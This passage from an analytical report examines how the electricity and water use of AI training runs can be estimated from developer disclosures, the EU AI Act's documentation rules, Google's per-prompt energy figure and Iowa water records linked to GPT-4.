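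Dividing Meta's 8,930 tonnes of emissions by the 21.6 GWh in the first step gives 0.414 t/MWh, very close to the grid factors for several of Meta's American sites. Meta therefore seems to have calculated emissions mainly from the chips' rated power, with little or nothing added for the servers and networks around them. An outsider who divided the tonnes by a normal grid factor would get about 22 GWh and underestimate the site's electricity use by nearly 40%.

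Meta's Llama 4 model card (2025) follows the same format. It gives 5.0 million H100-hours and 1,354 tonnes of location-based emissions for Llama 4 Scout, and 2.38 million H100-hours and 645 tonnes for Llama 4 Maverick. Market-based emissions are again zero for both. The card gives no figure for the biggest run of that generation, which was for Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta was still training and had used to help train Maverick.

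OpenAI's 2025 model card for gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model, gives 2.1 million H100-hours but no energy figure. The Swiss team that built Apertus, another downloadable model, estimated that year that computing took about 5 GWh. The team assumed 4,096 chips drawing 560 W each for about 90 days. That is as long as the example runs, but the chips needed only about 2.3 MW.

| Model | Published by the developer | Electricity (GWh) | Share of the smaller run |
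|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 30.84 million chip-hours | 35.5 | 11% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.0 million chip-hours | 5.8 | 1.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.38 million chip-hours | 2.7 | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million chip-hours | 2.7 | 0.8% |
| Apertus 70B | About 5 GWh | 5.0, chips only | 1.5% |

The figure for gpt-oss-120b assumes a PUE of 1.2, because OpenAI doesn't name the site.

Mistral published a broader study in July 2025, which put the emissions of its Mistral Large 2 model at 20,400 tonnes up to January of that year. That total covers training, use and hardware manufacturing, so the training run's electricity use can't be worked out from it without knowing each one's share.

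Most of these figures are calculations rather than measurements. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison and colleagues (2025) measured power use while training models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that it varied between about 15% and 85% of the hardware's maximum. They also found that earlier development work had about half the environmental impact of the final training runs. If a developer published measurements like these for a frontier run, outsiders would have much better evidence than a chip count and a rated power.

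It is unclear whether any developer has published the training energy of a frontier model released in 2026. OpenAI's chip count for GPT-6 Astra isn't enough to calculate that energy, which also depends on how long the chips ran. The models with the best public figures are therefore mostly far smaller than the models in the two example runs.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes training energy part of the technical documentation for general-purpose AI models. Annex XI requires the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". If the developer doesn't know the figure, it may base an estimate on the computing resources it used.

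The developer must give this documentation on request to national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models. The Act requires officials to protect confidential information. The separate documentation for companies that build products on the model doesn't have to include the model's energy use, and the public gets neither document.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, includes a documentation form on which providers report training energy in MWh, to at least two significant figures, and training time in both calendar days and chip-days. The smaller run could appear as 320,000 MWh over 90 days. An official would then know how long the run lasted and could calculate its size, an average of 148 MW. The form doesn't include the site, so the official would need more information to match the figure to a data centre's report.

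The developer also has to explain its method, which matters because the Act doesn't specify one. For Llama 3.1-405B, counting only the chips at full power gives 21.6 GWh, while the fuller estimate gives 35.5 GWh. The Commission may adopt rules on how to measure and calculate energy use, which would make the figures easier to compare.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk", a category presumed to include models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Both example runs would far exceed that threshold.

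The developer must have the documentation ready when it puts the model on the EU market, so the shortest possible reporting delay is the time between the end of training and release. That could be a few months, much less than for most yearly energy records. But officials may not ask for the document straight away, and a model that never reaches the EU market doesn't need one. The Act applies wherever the developer trained the model, so it can cover runs at American sites that never appear in the EU data-centre database.

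### Google's figure for one prompt

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth and colleagues found that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. This figure includes the AI chips, the rest of the servers, idle machines kept ready for use, and data-centre overhead. Counting only the active AI chips gives 0.10 Wh.

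Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt doesn't include training. At 0.24 Wh each, 1.35 trillion prompts would use as much electricity as the smaller run, but that comparison doesn't show how much electricity Google uses for either activity. Google didn't publish the number of prompts alongside the median. Even with that number, multiplying it by the median could give the wrong total, because a small share of very long prompts could use much of the electricity. The median therefore can't be used to calculate training's share of Google's yearly total by subtracting inference.

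### The Iowa water case

Water records from Iowa are the best-known utility records linked to a single training run. In September 2023, O'Brien and Fingerhut of the Associated Press reported in *Artificial intelligence technology behind ChatGPT was built in Iowa* that Microsoft's data centres in West Des Moines took in about 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022, the month before OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4.

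The figure came from West Des Moines Water Works and covered Microsoft's whole cluster of data centres there, not just the machines that trained GPT-4. It was about 6% of all the water used in the district that month.

The reporters learned of the run from company disclosures, not from the water record, and could then look for the matching water figure. Microsoft had announced in 2020 that it had built a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI, but had declined to say where. In late May 2023, its president, Brad Smith, disclosed that the company had trained GPT-4 in Iowa. OpenAI supplied the month in which training ended.

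| When | What became public | Source | Time after training ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | A supercomputer for OpenAI, without its location | Microsoft | Before the run |
| March 2023 | The GPT-4 model | OpenAI | About 7 months |
| Late May 2023 | The Iowa location | Microsoft | About 9 months |
| 9 September 2023 | Water use in July 2022 | West Des Moines Water Works, through the Associated Press | About 12 to 13 months |

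The water record was unusually good in that it gave a monthly figure for one customer in one city, and the utility could have read its meters within weeks, long before any yearly report. But the record alone might not have been enough to find the run, because hot weather is an obvious explanation for a high reading in July. According to a public Microsoft disclosure cited by the Associated Press, the company cools the Iowa data centres with outside air for much of the year and uses water only when the temperature rises above about 29°C (85°F).

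The link to training is weak, as a rough calculation shows. The 11.5 million gallons are about 43.5 million litres, and evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kWh of heat. If all the water evaporated, it would have removed 29 GWh of heat, an average of 39 MW over the month and about twice the 19 MW that Epoch AI lists for GPT-4. Some of the water probably drained away instead of evaporating, while outside air would have removed additional heat on cooler nights. The water use could therefore be consistent with a training run, ordinary cloud work or a mixture of the two.

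Data from earlier Julys would help if the weather was similar, but a rise could still come from new buildings. Microsoft was expanding in the area, and its Des Moines location used an average of 246 MW of electricity in the year to June 2025, about 13 times the GPT-4 estimate.

Local authorities had noticed Microsoft's water use without reference to GPT-4. A 2022 Water Works document said the utility and the city would consider more Microsoft data centres only if the company could significantly reduce its peak water use. The document was evidence of a large and growing cooling demand, but nobody outside the companies appears to have used it to identify a training run.

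The Associated Press also reported that Microsoft's worldwide water use rose by 34% between 2021 and 2022. Shaolei Ren, a researcher at the University of California, Riverside, who studies AI's environmental impact, thought AI probably caused much of the increase. His explanation of the trend is reasonable, but a worldwide total doesn't show how much of the increase came from GPT-4 or from Iowa.

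The water record therefore confirmed that the disclosed site was busy and added information about local water use to what people already knew about the run. It didn't reveal the run, and it became public about three to four months after Microsoft had named the location.
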